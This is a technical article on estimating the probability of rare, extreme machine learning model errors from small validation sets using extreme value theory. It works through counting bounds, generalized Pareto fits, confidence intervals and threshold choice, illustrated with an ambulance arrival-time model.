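# Estimating the probability of rare, extreme model errors from small validation sets

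## What a small validation set says about rare large errors

Developers usually judge a machine learning model by its errors on a validation set, a collection of examples with known answers that they keep out of training. The standard summaries of these errors are averages, such as the mean absolute error. An average describes ordinary performance but gives very little information about rare, very large errors, which do the most harm in many applications.

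Extreme value theory is the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample and with values larger than any in it. Engineers and hydrologists used it long before machine learning researchers did, because they had to estimate from a few decades of records how high a river might rise or how hard the wind might blow. Estimating the chance of a huge model error from a validation set is the same kind of problem, because there are few relevant data and the error in question is larger than any observed.

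Suppose a model predicts how many minutes an ambulance will take to reach a caller, and its developers have 1,000 validation calls. For each call they record the absolute error, the gap between the predicted and actual times. The largest error is 38 minutes. The developers want to know how often the model will be wrong by more than 60 minutes once dispatchers rely on it. In this example, n is the size of the validation set (1,000), x is the error threshold (60 minutes), and p is the tail probability, the chance that a new error exceeds x.

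### What counting alone can establish

None of the 1,000 errors exceeded 60 minutes. If the calls are independent and each has the same chance p of such an error, the chance of seeing none in n calls is (1 − p)^n. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, set this expression equal to 0.05 and solved for p, which gives a 95% upper bound on the failure rate:

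p ≤ 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n.

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. For the ambulance model, the bound is 0.299%, or one call in 334. Carter and Woolson, who were writing about small clinical trials, give an example in which none of seven patients lost hearing. This is enough to conclude, at 90% confidence, that the drug combination damages hearing in fewer than 31% of patients, but they warn that it does not show the combination is harmless.

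The bound is safe but crude. It uses only the fact that no error exceeded 60 minutes, so it would be the same whether the worst error was 2 minutes or 59. To lower it to one in 100,000, the developers would need about 300,000 calls without a failure. Estimating such a rate, rather than just bounding it, takes even more data. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) calculate that for a language model that answers correctly 99.999% of the time, estimating the failure rate of one in 100,000 with a standard error of one in a million takes about ten million answers. Such a model fails 10 times per million queries, while one with 99.9% accuracy fails 1,000 times, but a benchmark with a thousand questions can hardly show the difference.

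The other fact that needs no theory is that a new error from the same continuous distribution exceeds the largest of n earlier ones with probability 1/(n+1). All n+1 errors come from the same source, so each is equally likely to be the largest, and ties have probability zero. Junike and Oesting (2025), in *Accuracy estimation of neural networks by extreme value theory*, use this to argue that the maximum error on a test set is not a worst case, although many papers report it as if it were. We should expect the ambulance model's error to exceed its current maximum of 38 minutes on about ten of its next 10,000 calls.

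This 1/(n+1) chance is an average over all the validation sets the developers might have drawn, and the chance for an individual set can be much higher or lower. The true chance of exceeding the observed maximum is larger than q exactly when all n errors fall below the level that a share q of errors exceed, which has probability (1 − q)^n. With 1,000 errors, the chance of exceeding the observed maximum is above 1 in 334 for one validation set in twenty and below 1 in 19,500 for another one in twenty. The developers cannot tell from the data whether their set is one of these.

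So they know roughly how often the model's error will exceed 38 minutes, but not by how much. For a larger error x, such as 60 minutes, Markov's inequality caps the probability p of an error at least that large at the average of the errors' m-th powers, divided by x^m. Junike and Oesting applied it to a neural network that prices financial contracts. From a published mean squared error, they concluded that fewer than 0.15% of prices would be off by more than a third of a cent. In their own experiments, such caps were far above the true probabilities. The average also comes from the same small sample, so it leaves out any rare huge error that the sample missed.

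### Block maxima and threshold exceedances

Saying more requires an assumption about how the tail continues. *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (Engelke, Gnecco and Sabourin, 2026) explains that there is no information where there are no data, so any guarantee there needs an outside assumption. The assumption behind extreme value theory is fairly mild. By the central limit theorem, the average of many independent values is approximately normal for almost any distribution the values came from. A similar result holds for the largest values, with a different family of limiting distributions.

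The older version works with block maxima. Split the data into blocks of equal length, keep only the largest value in each, and let the blocks grow. If the distribution of the maximum settles down at all, after shifting and rescaling, it can only settle on a generalized extreme value distribution (GEV):

P(maximum ≤ y) = exp{−(1 + ξ(y − μ)/σ)^(−1/ξ)}.

Here μ sets the location, σ the scale, and ξ, the shape parameter, determines how the far tail behaves. For the ambulance errors, the method might use 20 blocks of 50 calls and fit the GEV to the 20 maxima. The other 980 errors would go unused, including two of the three worst if all three fell in the same block.

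The other version keeps every large value. Choose a high threshold u, say 20 minutes, and look only at the errors above it, the exceedances; write k for their number. As u rises toward the upper end of the distribution, the exceedances approach a generalized Pareto distribution (GPD):

P(error > x, given error > u) ≈ (1 + ξ(x − u)/σ)^(−1/ξ).

The scale σ here depends on the threshold and generally differs from the GEV's, but the shape ξ is the same. Smith and Weissman, in *Extreme Values*, credit James Pickands with proving that exceedances approach a GPD with shape ξ exactly when block maxima approach a GEV with the same ξ. Validation errors rarely come in natural blocks, as river levels do with years, so the threshold version suits them better, and most of the argument below uses it.

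Both theorems require the errors to be independent and to come from one fixed distribution. They also require the limit to exist, which depends on that distribution's tail. Nearly all continuous distributions met in practice meet this last condition, and Smith and Weissman remark that exceptions are hard to construct. One of theirs is a distribution in which the chance of exceeding x is 1/ln x, a tail that falls so slowly that one value in ten is above 22,000. A more ordinary exception is a classifier's record of right and wrong answers. Its largest value is 1, so there is no tail to extrapolate, and applying the theory to a classifier requires a graded score such as the loss. The independence condition can be relaxed. Belzile and Davison (2026), in *How long should a block be?*, describe the extension to series of dependent values, which works as long as extremes far apart in time are nearly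 independent.

### The tail estimate

The GPD covers only errors that have already passed the threshold. To get the probability for any new error, multiply by the chance of passing the threshold in the first place, and estimate that chance by counting:

p̂ = (k/n) · (1 + ξ̂(x − u)/σ̂)^(−1/ξ̂).

The hats mark values estimated from data. The factor k/n is the observed share of errors above u, and errors below u affect the estimate only through this factor. The second factor is the extrapolation, the estimated chance that an error above u also exceeds x. Developers usually obtain σ̂ and ξ̂ by maximum likelihood, choosing the values that make the k observed exceedances most probable. When ξ̂ is zero, the second factor becomes exp(−(x − u)/σ̂), and when the bracket is negative, the estimate is zero.

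Everything far from the data depends on ξ, and a familiar distribution illustrates each sign.

If errors are uniformly distributed between 0 and a maximum b, those above u are uniformly distributed between u and b, so the chance that one of them exceeds x falls linearly to zero at x = b. This is a GPD with ξ = −1 and σ = b − u. Any GPD with negative ξ has a largest possible value, called the endpoint, at u + σ/|ξ|, which is b in the uniform case.

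For exponentially distributed errors, ξ is zero. The tail has no upper limit, but its probability falls by a constant factor with each fixed increase in error. With σ = 5 minutes, each further 5 minutes divides the probability by about 2.7. The normal and lognormal distributions also have a limiting shape of zero, though the lognormal's tail is considerably longer, so a shape of zero covers a wide range of tail behaviour.

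The Pareto distribution is the standard heavy-tailed distribution. Its chance of exceeding x is proportional to x^(−α), so doubling the error divides the probability by 2^α, regardless of how large the error already is. Its exceedances over u follow a GPD exactly, with ξ = 1/α and σ = u/α. A smaller α gives a larger ξ and a heavier tail. When ξ ≥ 1, the average error is infinite.

Suppose that 50 of the 1,000 ambulance errors exceed 20 minutes, and that they lie 5 minutes above the threshold on average. The mean of a GPD above its threshold is σ/(1 − ξ), so many pairs of shape and scale match that average. Three of them:

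| Shape ξ̂ | Scale σ̂ (minutes) | Endpoint | Errors above 38 minutes expected in 1,000 calls | Estimated chance of an error above 60 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 6 | 50 minutes | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0 | 5 | none | 1.4 | 1 in 60,000 |
| 0.2 | 4 | none | 2.0 | 1 in 4,900 |

The last row is a Pareto tail with α = 5, so its second factor is (20/60)^5, or 1 in 243. A largest error of 38 minutes would be unremarkable under any of the three tails, but over a million calls they predict zero, about 17 and about 200 errors above an hour, respectively. One shape would fit real data somewhat better than the others, but with 50 exceedances the difference is often small, and the sign of ξ̂ is then a poor basis for calling a model's errors bounded.

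Sometimes the developers know on other grounds that the error has a finite endpoint. Junike and Oesting point out that if a neural network and the function it approximates are both continuous, and the inputs stay within a closed, bounded region, the error cannot be infinite. From this they infer that ξ is negative or zero, and they propose an estimator that is always negative. However, Fraga Alves (2013), in *Estimation of the finite right endpoint in the Gumbel domain*, shows that some distributions with a finite endpoint have a limiting shape of exactly zero. A bounded error therefore does not guarantee a negative ξ, and u + σ̂/|ξ̂| may not be a good estimate of the bound.

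They tested the method with plentiful data, training a network to price options and drawing 100 test sets of 100,000 contracts each, so that the pooled sets could stand in for the truth. From a single set, with a threshold of about a third of a cent and 270 exceedances, they estimated that 0.26% of pricing errors would exceed the threshold, against a true 0.25%. The estimated tail followed the true one down to probabilities of about 0.01%, then became unreliable because the estimated endpoint was uncertain. Since 0.01% of 100,000 is ten contracts, the method did well where each test set still held some errors of the size being estimated, and became unreliable at roughly the level of rarity where the ambulance developers' question begins.

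A calculation can also use the wrong sign for ξ. Michelucci and Venturini (2025), in *New Statistical Framework for Extreme Error Probability in High-Stakes Domains*, applied both limit theorems to validation errors. In one experiment, a linear regression predicted national life expectancy from health indicators with a mean absolute error of 2.8 years. They split the 1,853 records at random many times, recorded the largest validation error in each split, and fitted a GEV with μ = 18.2, σ = 1.56 and ξ = −0.296. They report that the error stays below 25.6 years in 95% of cases, where the error is the largest among the 370 or so predictions in a split. With these parameters, the upper endpoint is μ + σ/|ξ|, or 23.5 years, so the 95% level cannot be 25.6. Using +0.296 for the shape reproduces their 25.6, while −0.296 gives 21.3 years. This mistake is easy to make because some software packages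 write the shape with the opposite sign. The broader point of their experiment still holds, since either figure is many times the mean absolute error.

### Confidence intervals and coverage

Another 1,000 calls could have given a different p̂. A confidence interval is meant to express this uncertainty. It is a range of values for p, computed from the data by a fixed procedure. The procedure's coverage is how often the range would contain the true p over many repetitions with fresh data, and it should be 95% for a 95% interval.

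The 3/n bound is a simple example. Suppose the true rate of errors above an hour were 0.3%. About 5% of validation sets of 1,000 calls would contain no such error, and developers who drew one of them would report an upper bound of 0.299%, just below the true rate. The method allows for these 5% of misses. The 95% describes how often the method's intervals contain p over many validation sets, but it is often misread as the probability that the one interval on the page contains p. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, trace the definition to the statistician Jerzy Neyman, who stressed repeatedly that coverage describes a long run of intervals and holds only if the model behind them is valid.

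The 3/n bound is valid if the calls are independent and future calls resemble the validation calls. An interval around the tail estimate also requires the tail to follow a GPD from the threshold to x and beyond. With this extra assumption, the interval can be far more specific than "below 0.3%". If the assumption fails, the interval looks just as precise, but its coverage may be well under 95% with nothing in the output to show it.

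### Where the trouble comes from

An estimate of this kind can be wrong because it rests on few exceedances, because the dataset is too small for the limit to be a good approximation, or because the errors are not independent draws from one distribution.

It is easy to overlook how few exceedances a seemingly large validation set contains. The ambulance developers have 1,000 errors but fit their tail to only 50 of them. Engelke and colleagues call the number of exceedances, k, the effective sample size, and the theoretical guarantees they review improve with k, not with the total number of errors, n. With so few values, ξ̂ and σ̂ vary a lot between validation sets, and the formula magnifies that variation as x moves away from the data.

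Lowering the threshold brings in more errors, but the GPD is only a limit for high thresholds and may describe the exceedances badly at a lower one. Block length involves a similar tradeoff, since shorter blocks give more maxima but the GEV approximates them less well. Belzile and Davison fitted the GEV to 921 daily maximum wind gusts from a weather station in Southern California, the strongest of them 92 miles per hour. When they treated each day as its own block, the estimated fifty-year maximum was very far above 92. Fits to the same data with blocks longer than two days gave much more moderate estimates, which roughly agreed with one another.

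Even when k is large and the threshold high, an estimate can be wrong if the errors are dependent or their distribution changes. Michelucci and Venturini acknowledge that their method assumes a stationary error distribution and that errors may drift once a model is in use. Their repeated splits also draw on the same 1,853 records each time, so the maxima they collect are not independent. The error rate can also change while the model stays the same. Kim and colleagues gave a small open-weight language model many variants of one arithmetic problem about juggling balls, and 82% of its failures fell on variants containing the fraction 2/7. If that fraction appears more often in users' questions than in the validation set, the failure rate in use can be higher than an interval computed from that set would suggest.

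## How the interval widens with fewer errors and longer extrapolation

The precision of the ambulance developers' fit depends on the number of exceedances, 50, not on the 1,000 calls. A team with a million calls and a threshold that only 50 errors exceeded would estimate the shape ξ no more precisely. But its threshold would be much higher, so it would need to extrapolate less, or not at all, to reach an error of an hour.

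### The uncertainty in shape and scale

When k is large, the maximum likelihood estimates ξ̂ and σ̂ are approximately normal around the true values, with

var ξ̂ = (1 + ξ)²/k,

var σ̂ = 2σ²(1 + ξ)/k,

cov(ξ̂, σ̂) = −σ(1 + ξ)/k.

Drees, Ferreira and de Haan (2004), in *On maximum likelihood estimation of the extreme value index*, credit this result to a 1987 paper by Richard Smith, who assumed that the analyst fixes the threshold in advance. If the developers instead put the threshold at their 51st largest error, the variance of σ̂ rises by σ²ξ²/k, which is negligible when the shape ξ is near zero. *Exponentiated Generalized Pareto Distribution* (2017) shows that taking logarithms of the exceedances before fitting changes neither the maximum likelihood estimates nor their covariance.

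The formulas apply only when ξ is above −1/2. Below that the estimator behaves irregularly, and below −1 the likelihood has no maximum, because it grows without limit as the endpoint falls towards the largest observed error. This restriction seldom matters in practice, since estimates below −0.3 are rare in applications, as Belzile and Davison (2021) remark in *Improved inference on risk measures for univariate extremes*.

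For ξ near zero, the 95% interval for the shape is ξ̂ ± 1.96/√k:

| Exceedances k | Calls needed if 5% of errors pass the threshold | 95% half-width for ξ |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 500 | 0.39 |
| 50 | 1,000 | 0.28 |
| 100 | 2,000 | 0.20 |
| 400 | 8,000 | 0.10 |

The developers have to quadruple their data to halve the interval for the shape. With 50 exceedances and ξ̂ = 0, it runs from −0.28 to 0.28, which includes all three shapes they considered earlier (−0.2, 0 and 0.2). The interval is wider for heavier tails, at ±0.42 for the same 50 exceedances and a shape of 0.5. Junike and Oesting suggest that a threshold passed by about 1% of errors, rather than 5%, is often reasonable. For 1,000 calls, that leaves ten exceedances and a half-width of 0.62 at ξ̂ = 0, if the normal approximation still holds with so few values.

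The shape is hard to estimate precisely because the estimate depends heavily on a few of the largest errors. Drees and colleagues show that the fit gives ξ̂ = 0 exactly when the average squared excess over the threshold is twice the square of the average excess. The ambulance errors have an average excess of 5 minutes, so ξ̂ = 0 means an average squared excess of 50. The single 38-minute error, with an excess of 18 minutes, contributes 6.5 of that 50.

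Drees and colleagues give a simple formula for the shape that uses only these two averages and agrees with maximum likelihood in large samples when the true shape is zero. If the model had missed this one call by 48 minutes, ξ̂ would move from 0 to 0.08. If it had missed by 28 minutes, ξ̂ would be −0.03. The estimated chance of an error above 50 minutes would be about 3 in 10,000 in the first case and 0.6 in 10,000 in the second, a fivefold difference that comes from one call in a thousand.

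The estimates ξ̂ and σ̂ have negative covariance because a fit with a longer tail must have a smaller scale to match the same average excess. Their correlation is about −0.7 near ξ = 0. Because of this negative relationship, their errors partly cancel in the next step.

### From the parameters to the tail probability

Take an error of 50 minutes, which is nearer to the data than an hour. With ξ̂ = 0 and σ̂ = 5, it lies 30 minutes above the threshold, or y = (x − u)/σ̂ = 6 scale units. The estimate is

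p̂ = 0.05 · e^(−6) = 1.2 in 10,000.

To see how far this could be off, note that near ξ = 0 the logarithm of the GPD factor is approximately −y + ξy²/2. A small error in ξ̂ therefore moves log p̂ by y²/2 times as much, and a small proportional error in σ̂ moves it by y times as much. Combining these with the covariance above gives

var(log p̂) ≈ (y⁴/4 − y³ + 2y²)/k.

The y⁴ term comes from error in the estimated shape, the y² term from error in the estimated scale, and the y³ term from the negative correlation between the two estimates. Sampling error in the fraction k/n adds only about 1/k to the variance. Far from the threshold the y⁴ term dominates, so the width of the interval for log p̂ grows with the square of the distance.

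For y = 6 and k = 50, the variance is 180/50 = 3.6 and the standard error is about 1.9. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or 3.7, on either side of log p̂. Dividing and multiplying p̂ by about 41 therefore gives the interval's endpoints, 3 in a million and 5 in 1,000.

More directly, the developers could vary ξ across its own 95% interval and adjust σ according to the correlation between them. Near ξ = 0, this means setting σ = σ̂(1 − ξ), which keeps the average excess at 5 minutes. At ξ = 0.28, the scale is 3.6 minutes and the chance of an error above 50 minutes is about 7 in 10,000. At ξ = −0.28, the scale is 6.4 minutes and the distribution ends at 43 minutes, so the chance is zero.

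Here are both calculations for several levels of error, in expected errors per 10,000 calls:

| Error level | Estimate | Log-scale interval | Range from moving ξ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 68 | 39 to 118 | 64 to 68 |
| 40 minutes | 9.2 | 1.9 to 44 | 0.3 to 17 |
| 50 minutes | 1.2 | 0.03 to 51 | 0 to 7 |
| 60 minutes | 0.17 | 0.0002 to 186 | 0 to 3 |

The upper limits of the log-scale interval rise with the error level, from 44 per 10,000 at 40 minutes to 186 per 10,000 at an hour. The true rate can't rise this way, since every error above an hour is also above 40 minutes. The limits also conflict with the 3/n bound, which limits the rate of errors above 50 minutes to about 30 per 10,000. If the true rate were 51 per 10,000, the chance of seeing no such errors would be under 1%.

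The two answers differ partly because varying ξ changes the scale only as much as the change in shape implies. This leaves out the remaining error in σ̂, which accounts for a fifth of the variance. That omission alone would lower the factor at 50 minutes from 41 to 28.

The rest of the gap comes from curvature. The log-scale formula treats log p̂ as a straight line in ξ, with its slope at ξ̂, but the true curve gets flatter as ξ rises and steeper as ξ falls. When ξ goes from 0 to 0.28, log p̂ rises by 1.7, while the straight line predicts 3.3. When ξ goes to −0.28, log p̂ falls to minus infinity, because 50 minutes is past the fitted distribution's endpoint. So the log-scale interval extends much too high and, if anything, not low enough. The range from moving ξ has a more believable shape, but it is somewhat too narrow and is not a proper 95% interval for p.

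At 30 minutes, the shape hardly affects the estimate. That level is two scale units above the threshold, where the y²/2 effect of the shape and the opposite effect of the scale cancel. Three GPD tails with the same average excess nearly cross there, so an estimate can look stable close to the data and become unstable a little further out.

### How far is too far

Litvinova and Silvapulle (2020), in *Consistency of full-sample bootstrap for estimating high-quantile, tail probability, and tail index*, state when the straight-line approximation is safe. They measure extrapolation distance as d = k/(np), the number of exceedances divided by the expected number of errors above x in the sample. The relative standard error of p̂ is then roughly w/√k, where w depends on d and ξ, and their theory holds only when w is small compared with √k. At ξ = 0, w is (log d)²/2.

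For the ambulance model at 50 minutes, d is 50/0.124, or about 400, and its logarithm is 6. This makes w equal to 18, while √k is only √50, or 7.1, so the condition fails badly. For w to be a third of √k at the same threshold, the developers would need about 2,900 exceedances, or 58,000 calls. Junike and Oesting were much better placed because d was only 270/10 = 27 at the 0.01% level, the limit of their reliable estimates. With a shape near zero, w would be 5.4 at that level, compared with a √k of 16.4.

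How fast the uncertainty grows also depends on the tail's shape. For a heavy tail, it grows only in proportion to log d. *Second-order refined peaks-over-threshold modelling for heavy-tailed distributions* (Beirlant, Joossens and Segers, 2009) proves this for a broad class of heavy-tailed distributions. This growth still constrains current work, such as the forecasting method in *Conditional Extreme Market Risk Forecasting from Intraday Return Curves* (2026), which requires √k to be large compared with the logarithm of the extrapolation distance. More extreme forecasts therefore need more exceedances. For a bounded tail, w grows like a power of d, because a small shift in the endpoint can change p from positive to zero.

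The width of a reported interval depends on ξ̂, which is itself poorly known. Suppose the same 50 ambulance errors, with the same 5-minute average excess, had given ξ̂ = 0.2. The log-scale interval at 50 minutes would then be a factor of 8 either way. With ξ̂ = −0.1 it would be a factor of about 1,900, and with ξ̂ = −0.2 the estimate would be zero, which has no logarithm. All of these shapes are compatible with the data, so a team whose sample happens to look heavy-tailed will report a much tighter interval, in relative terms, than a team whose sample looks light-tailed.

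Belzile and Davison warn that the usual interval, the estimate plus or minus a multiple of the standard error, can be appalling for extremes, and that working on a transformed scale may not fix it. They start from the profile likelihood instead. For each candidate value of the quantity of interest, such as p, this method finds the best-fitting GPD among those that give that value. The interval contains every candidate whose best fit is not much worse than the best fit overall. Depending on the data, it can extend further on one side of the estimate than the other, and it gives equivalent answers for p and log p.

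Their example uses daily rainfall at an airport on the Venezuelan coast, where landslides after a storm in December 1999 killed an estimated 30,000 people. The records up to November 1999 contained 142 days with more than 27 mm of rain. Belzile and Davison used these to estimate a median of 148 mm for the largest daily rainfall in 50 years, with a 95% profile interval from 109 to 247 mm. The interval reaches 39 mm below the estimate and 99 mm above it, so a symmetric interval would have left out much of the risk. The upper limit is more than twice the lower, even though the rainfall records contain nearly three times as many exceedances as the ambulance developers have.

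Litvinova and Silvapulle use the bootstrap instead. They draw many samples of size n with replacement from the observed data, refit the tail to each, and calculate the interval from the spread of the results. They tried this on 2,156 Danish fire insurance claims to estimate the chance of a loss above 300 million kroner, a level that none of the claims reached. The bootstrap interval was close to the one from the large-sample formula, and the estimates were stable when they used between 45 and 105 exceedances. This agreement is mild evidence that the arithmetic is right, but both intervals depend on the same claims and the same GPD.

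No method makes the intervals narrow. Davison and colleagues (2012) write in *Statistical Modeling of Spatial Extremes* that uncertainty can rise sharply further into the tail, and that the alarming width of the resulting intervals seems intrinsic to the problem.

### When counting beats extrapolation

Ahn, Juneja and colleagues (2025), in *Data-Driven Estimation of Tail Probabilities under Varying Distributional Assumptions*, argue that extrapolation this uncertain is not worth doing for many of the probabilities people care about. They asked how many samples a method needs for its estimate of p to fall within 10% of the truth with 95% probability.

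Estimating p, the probability of a value above x, by plain counting takes about 480/p samples, or 480 million when p is one in a million. About 480 of the samples then fall above x. This count has a standard deviation of about 22, so an error of 10% is a little over two standard deviations. Knowing the type of distribution greatly reduces the number of samples needed. The number then grows only in proportion to log(1/p) for a normal distribution with known variance, and in proportion to the square of log(1/p) for a normal with unknown variance, an exponential or a Pareto.

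Ahn and colleagues then tested the generalized Pareto distribution (GPD) on data generated from a GPD with shape 0.5 and scale 1, so the model was exactly right for all values and the choice of threshold introduced no error. They increased the sample size until 95% of 1,000 repeated estimates were within 10% of the true value. For probabilities of around one in a million or larger, counting needed fewer samples than fitting the GPD. They conclude that counting may be the most reliable option for probabilities between one in 10,000 and one in 100, which are common in applications.

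Another experiment, reported without detailed figures, used data that did not follow a GPD exactly. The density was proportional to (log(1 + x)/(1 + x))³, whose tail approaches a GPD very slowly because of the logarithm. The aim was to estimate a probability of about one in a million by fitting a GPD above a threshold. Even with more than 10⁹ samples, none of the many thresholds tried gave an estimate within 10% of the true value. With 10⁹ samples, about 1,000 values would exceed the extreme level, and counting them would estimate the probability with a relative standard error of about 3%.

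Their last example shows how much the choice of distribution matters. For a dataset with mean 10 and variance 2, a fitted normal distribution gives a probability of about 4 in a million of exceeding 16.3, while a GPD fitted to the same data gives a probability about 1,000 times higher. Counting the values above 16.3 can often settle a disagreement this large, because the GPD predicts about four in every 1,000 and the normal distribution predicts essentially none.

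How far the result carries over to validation errors depends partly on how they fitted the GPD. They estimated the shape with a version of the Hill estimator instead of maximum likelihood. The Hill estimator averages the logarithms of the ratios between the largest values and a slightly smaller one, and it works well for a pure Pareto tail. Beirlant and colleagues give its variance as ξ²/k, compared with (1 + ξ)²/k for the maximum likelihood GPD fit. For a Student t distribution with four degrees of freedom, the Hill estimator's variance is 25 times smaller.

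The Hill estimator is biased when the tail is not yet Pareto. The GPD in Ahn and colleagues' test is a Pareto only after adding 2 to every value, so the estimator is biased there unless it uses only the very largest values. In their theorem, the required sample grows like (log(1/p)/δ)⁴ for a shape of 0.5, where δ is the relative accuracy. With p at one in a million and δ at 10%, that is about 360 million before multiplying by an unknown constant, which is close to what counting needs. The theorem also requires a shape below 0.5, so their test case falls just outside it.

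The covariance formulas at the start of this section suggest that maximum likelihood would need about half a million samples for the same task, a thousandth as many as counting. This is expected because maximum likelihood uses data efficiently when the model is right. The crossover at one in a million therefore has more to do with the Hill estimator than with the GPD. The result of the experiment with 10⁹ samples is harder to attribute to the estimator, because the problem there was the gap between the true tail and any GPD, which a more efficient estimator does not close.

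More importantly, counting looks good in these experiments because the samples are large enough for hundreds of values to exceed x. Validation sets are rarely that large. If the true chance of an error above 50 minutes is 1 in 10,000, the ambulance developers should expect only 0.1 such errors in their validation set (np = 0.1). About nine times out of ten they will see none and estimate a rate of zero, and the tenth time they will see one and estimate a rate ten times too high. *Estimation and Inference of Extremal Quantile Treatment Effects for Heavy-Tailed Distributions* (2021) illustrates the same problem for extreme quantiles, the levels that only a small share p of values exceed. The empirical estimates are strongly biased when np is below 1, while extrapolating from the top 10% of the data is approximately unbiased.

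A better counting method would not help, because *On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass* (2015) proves that no method can estimate the chance of exceeding the sample maximum with reliable relative accuracy for every distribution.

Most developers also don't need accuracy within 10%, and may only want to know whether a failure happens once in 10,000 calls or once in 1,000. Because the interval narrows in proportion to 1/√k, accepting an estimate within a factor of ten instead of within 10% reduces the data needed by a factor of nearly 600. The table below applies the variance formula to the most favourable case, in which errors above the threshold follow a GPD exactly, with a shape of zero. It assumes that 5% of errors pass the threshold and that the developers use maximum likelihood. The last column gives the number of failure-free calls needed to show, by counting, that the rate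 is below ten times p.

| True p | Counting, within 10% | GPD fit, within 10% | GPD fit, within a factor of 10 | Failure-free calls to bound the rate at 10p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 4.8 million | 1.8 million | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 48 million | 7 million | 12,000 | 30,000 |
| 1 in a million | 480 million | 20 million | 35,000 | 300,000 |

The figures for a factor of ten are rough, because the straight-line approximation is poor at these sample sizes and the true interval extends further down than up, but the first row partly supports Ahn and colleagues. For a rate of 1 in 10,000 and 10% accuracy, a perfect fit saves less than two thirds of the data, and a modest bias from the threshold would cancel that saving. Even at a factor of ten, 3,000 clean calls give the same upper limit with no assumption about the tail. Extrapolation has a clearer advantage at one in a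 million, where the fit needs about a ninth as many calls as a clean run, though it relies on the GPD holding over a much longer distance.

With 1,000 calls, the ambulance developers are close to the point where the two methods give the same upper limit. Counting shows that the model misses by more than 50 minutes on fewer than 30 calls in 10,000. Varying ξ across its interval gives an upper limit of about 7 in 10,000, roughly four times lower, but this holds only if the errors beyond 38 minutes follow the same pattern as the 50 used for the fit.

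## When the sample is too small for the limit theorems to hold

The intervals so far have assumed that the 50 ambulance errors above 20 minutes follow a GPD exactly. The limit theorem guarantees this only as the threshold rises towards the largest possible value, and the formulas for precision hold only as the number of exceedances k grows. Theorists satisfy both conditions by letting the sample size n grow without limit, so that k rises while k/n falls to zero. The ambulance developers have a fixed sample of 1,000 calls, so raising the threshold leaves them with fewer exceedances.

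A low threshold therefore causes bias and a high one causes variance. Belzile and Davison (2026), in *Choosing the Threshold in Extreme Value Analysis*, review more than 40 procedures for balancing the two and find none entirely satisfactory. In one simulation, they drew samples of 2,000 from 16 known distributions and estimated the level that one value in 1,000 exceeds. Because they knew the true level, they could identify the threshold that gave the best estimate. It was usually between the 87th and 90th percentiles, which leaves 200 to 260 exceedances. Bias mattered little because the target was close to the data, with two values expected beyond it in each sample. The best threshold could be different for a target much further out.

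The choice can matter a lot on real data. Belzile and Davison applied the procedures to 3,311 summer rainfall totals from Padova, Italy, to estimate the 100-year rainfall level. Fourteen procedures that fit a GPD kept between 34 and 663 exceedances and gave shape estimates from 0.07 to 0.24, but their 100-year levels all fell between 108 and 125 mm. Another 21 procedures, nearly all using the Hill estimator, kept between 1 and 665 exceedances and gave levels from 48 to 348 mm.

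### The pre-asymptotic shape

The bias arises because the best-fitting shape changes with the threshold. To see how, let F(u) be the share of errors at or below u, let f(u) be their density there, and define

h(u) = (1 − F(u))/f(u).

This ratio, the reciprocal hazard h, measures the scale of the tail at u. For a GPD, h is the straight line σ + ξ(x − u), so its slope equals the shape ξ at every level. For other distributions h is curved, and its slope h′(u) approaches the limiting ξ as u rises. The slope at the chosen threshold is called the pre-asymptotic shape. Belzile and Davison credit Richard Smith with showing in 1987 that a GPD with this shape can approximate the exceedances better than one with the limiting shape.

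For Gaussian errors, the slope is h′(u) = u·h(u) − 1, with u in standard deviations. At the 95th percentile, u = 1.645 and h = 0.485, so the pre-asymptotic shape is 0.797 − 1, or −0.20, while the limiting shape is zero. The table compares this gap with the standard error of ξ̂, which is about 1/√k.

| Threshold percentile | Pre-asymptotic shape | Standard error, 1,000 calls | Standard error, 100,000 calls |
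|---|---|---|---|
| 90th | −0.27 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| 95th | −0.20 | 0.14 | 0.014 |
| 99th | −0.13 | 0.32 | 0.03 |
| 99.9th | −0.08 | one exceedance, no fit | 0.10 |

With 1,000 calls, a threshold high enough to bring the shape parameter near zero leaves almost no data to fit. The estimate is precise with 100,000 calls, but at the first three thresholds it is several standard errors from zero.

The slope at the threshold overstates the problem somewhat, because a fit uses the whole tail above u, where h′ is closer to its limit. Belzile and Davison fitted GPDs to ten million Gaussian exceedances over each of the first three thresholds and found shapes of −0.123, −0.117 and −0.088. All three are still clearly negative, although Gaussian errors have no upper bound. *Is there a cap on longevity?* (2021) makes the same point about human lifetimes. A lifetime distribution with a limiting shape of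 zero can be better fitted, at lower thresholds, by a negative shape, which implies a maximum age that the distribution does not have.

A fitted shape can give accurate estimates even when it differs from its limit. The lognormal distribution also has a limiting shape of zero, but Belzile and Davison fitted a shape of 0.25 to a million exceedances of its 95th percentile. Their estimate of the level that one value in 1,000 exceeds was within 0.1% of the true level when they used 0.25, but only 68% of it when they used zero. For moderate extrapolation, the shape that suits the threshold is therefore a better choice than the limiting one, though it no longer fits further out.

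### The parameter stability plot

Analysts usually look for a good threshold with a parameter stability plot. If the exceedances over u follow a GPD with scale σ and shape ξ, the exceedances over any higher threshold v also follow one, with the same shape and with scale σ + ξ(v − u). The estimated shape should therefore stop changing once the threshold is high enough.

To draw the plot, the ambulance developers would choose a series of thresholds, say every four minutes from 12 to 28. They would fit a GPD to the exceedances over each one and plot ξ̂, with its 95% interval, against the threshold. They would then use the lowest threshold above which ξ̂ varies no more than sampling error could explain. They could also check the scale estimates, since σ̂ − ξ̂u should be constant from that threshold on.

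If the tail is roughly exponential, with a mean excess of 5 minutes, the developers would have about this much to work with:

| Threshold (minutes) | Exceedances | 95% half-width for ξ |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 248 | 0.12 |
| 16 | 111 | 0.19 |
| 20 | 50 | 0.28 |
| 24 | 22 | 0.42 |
| 28 | 10 | 0.62 |

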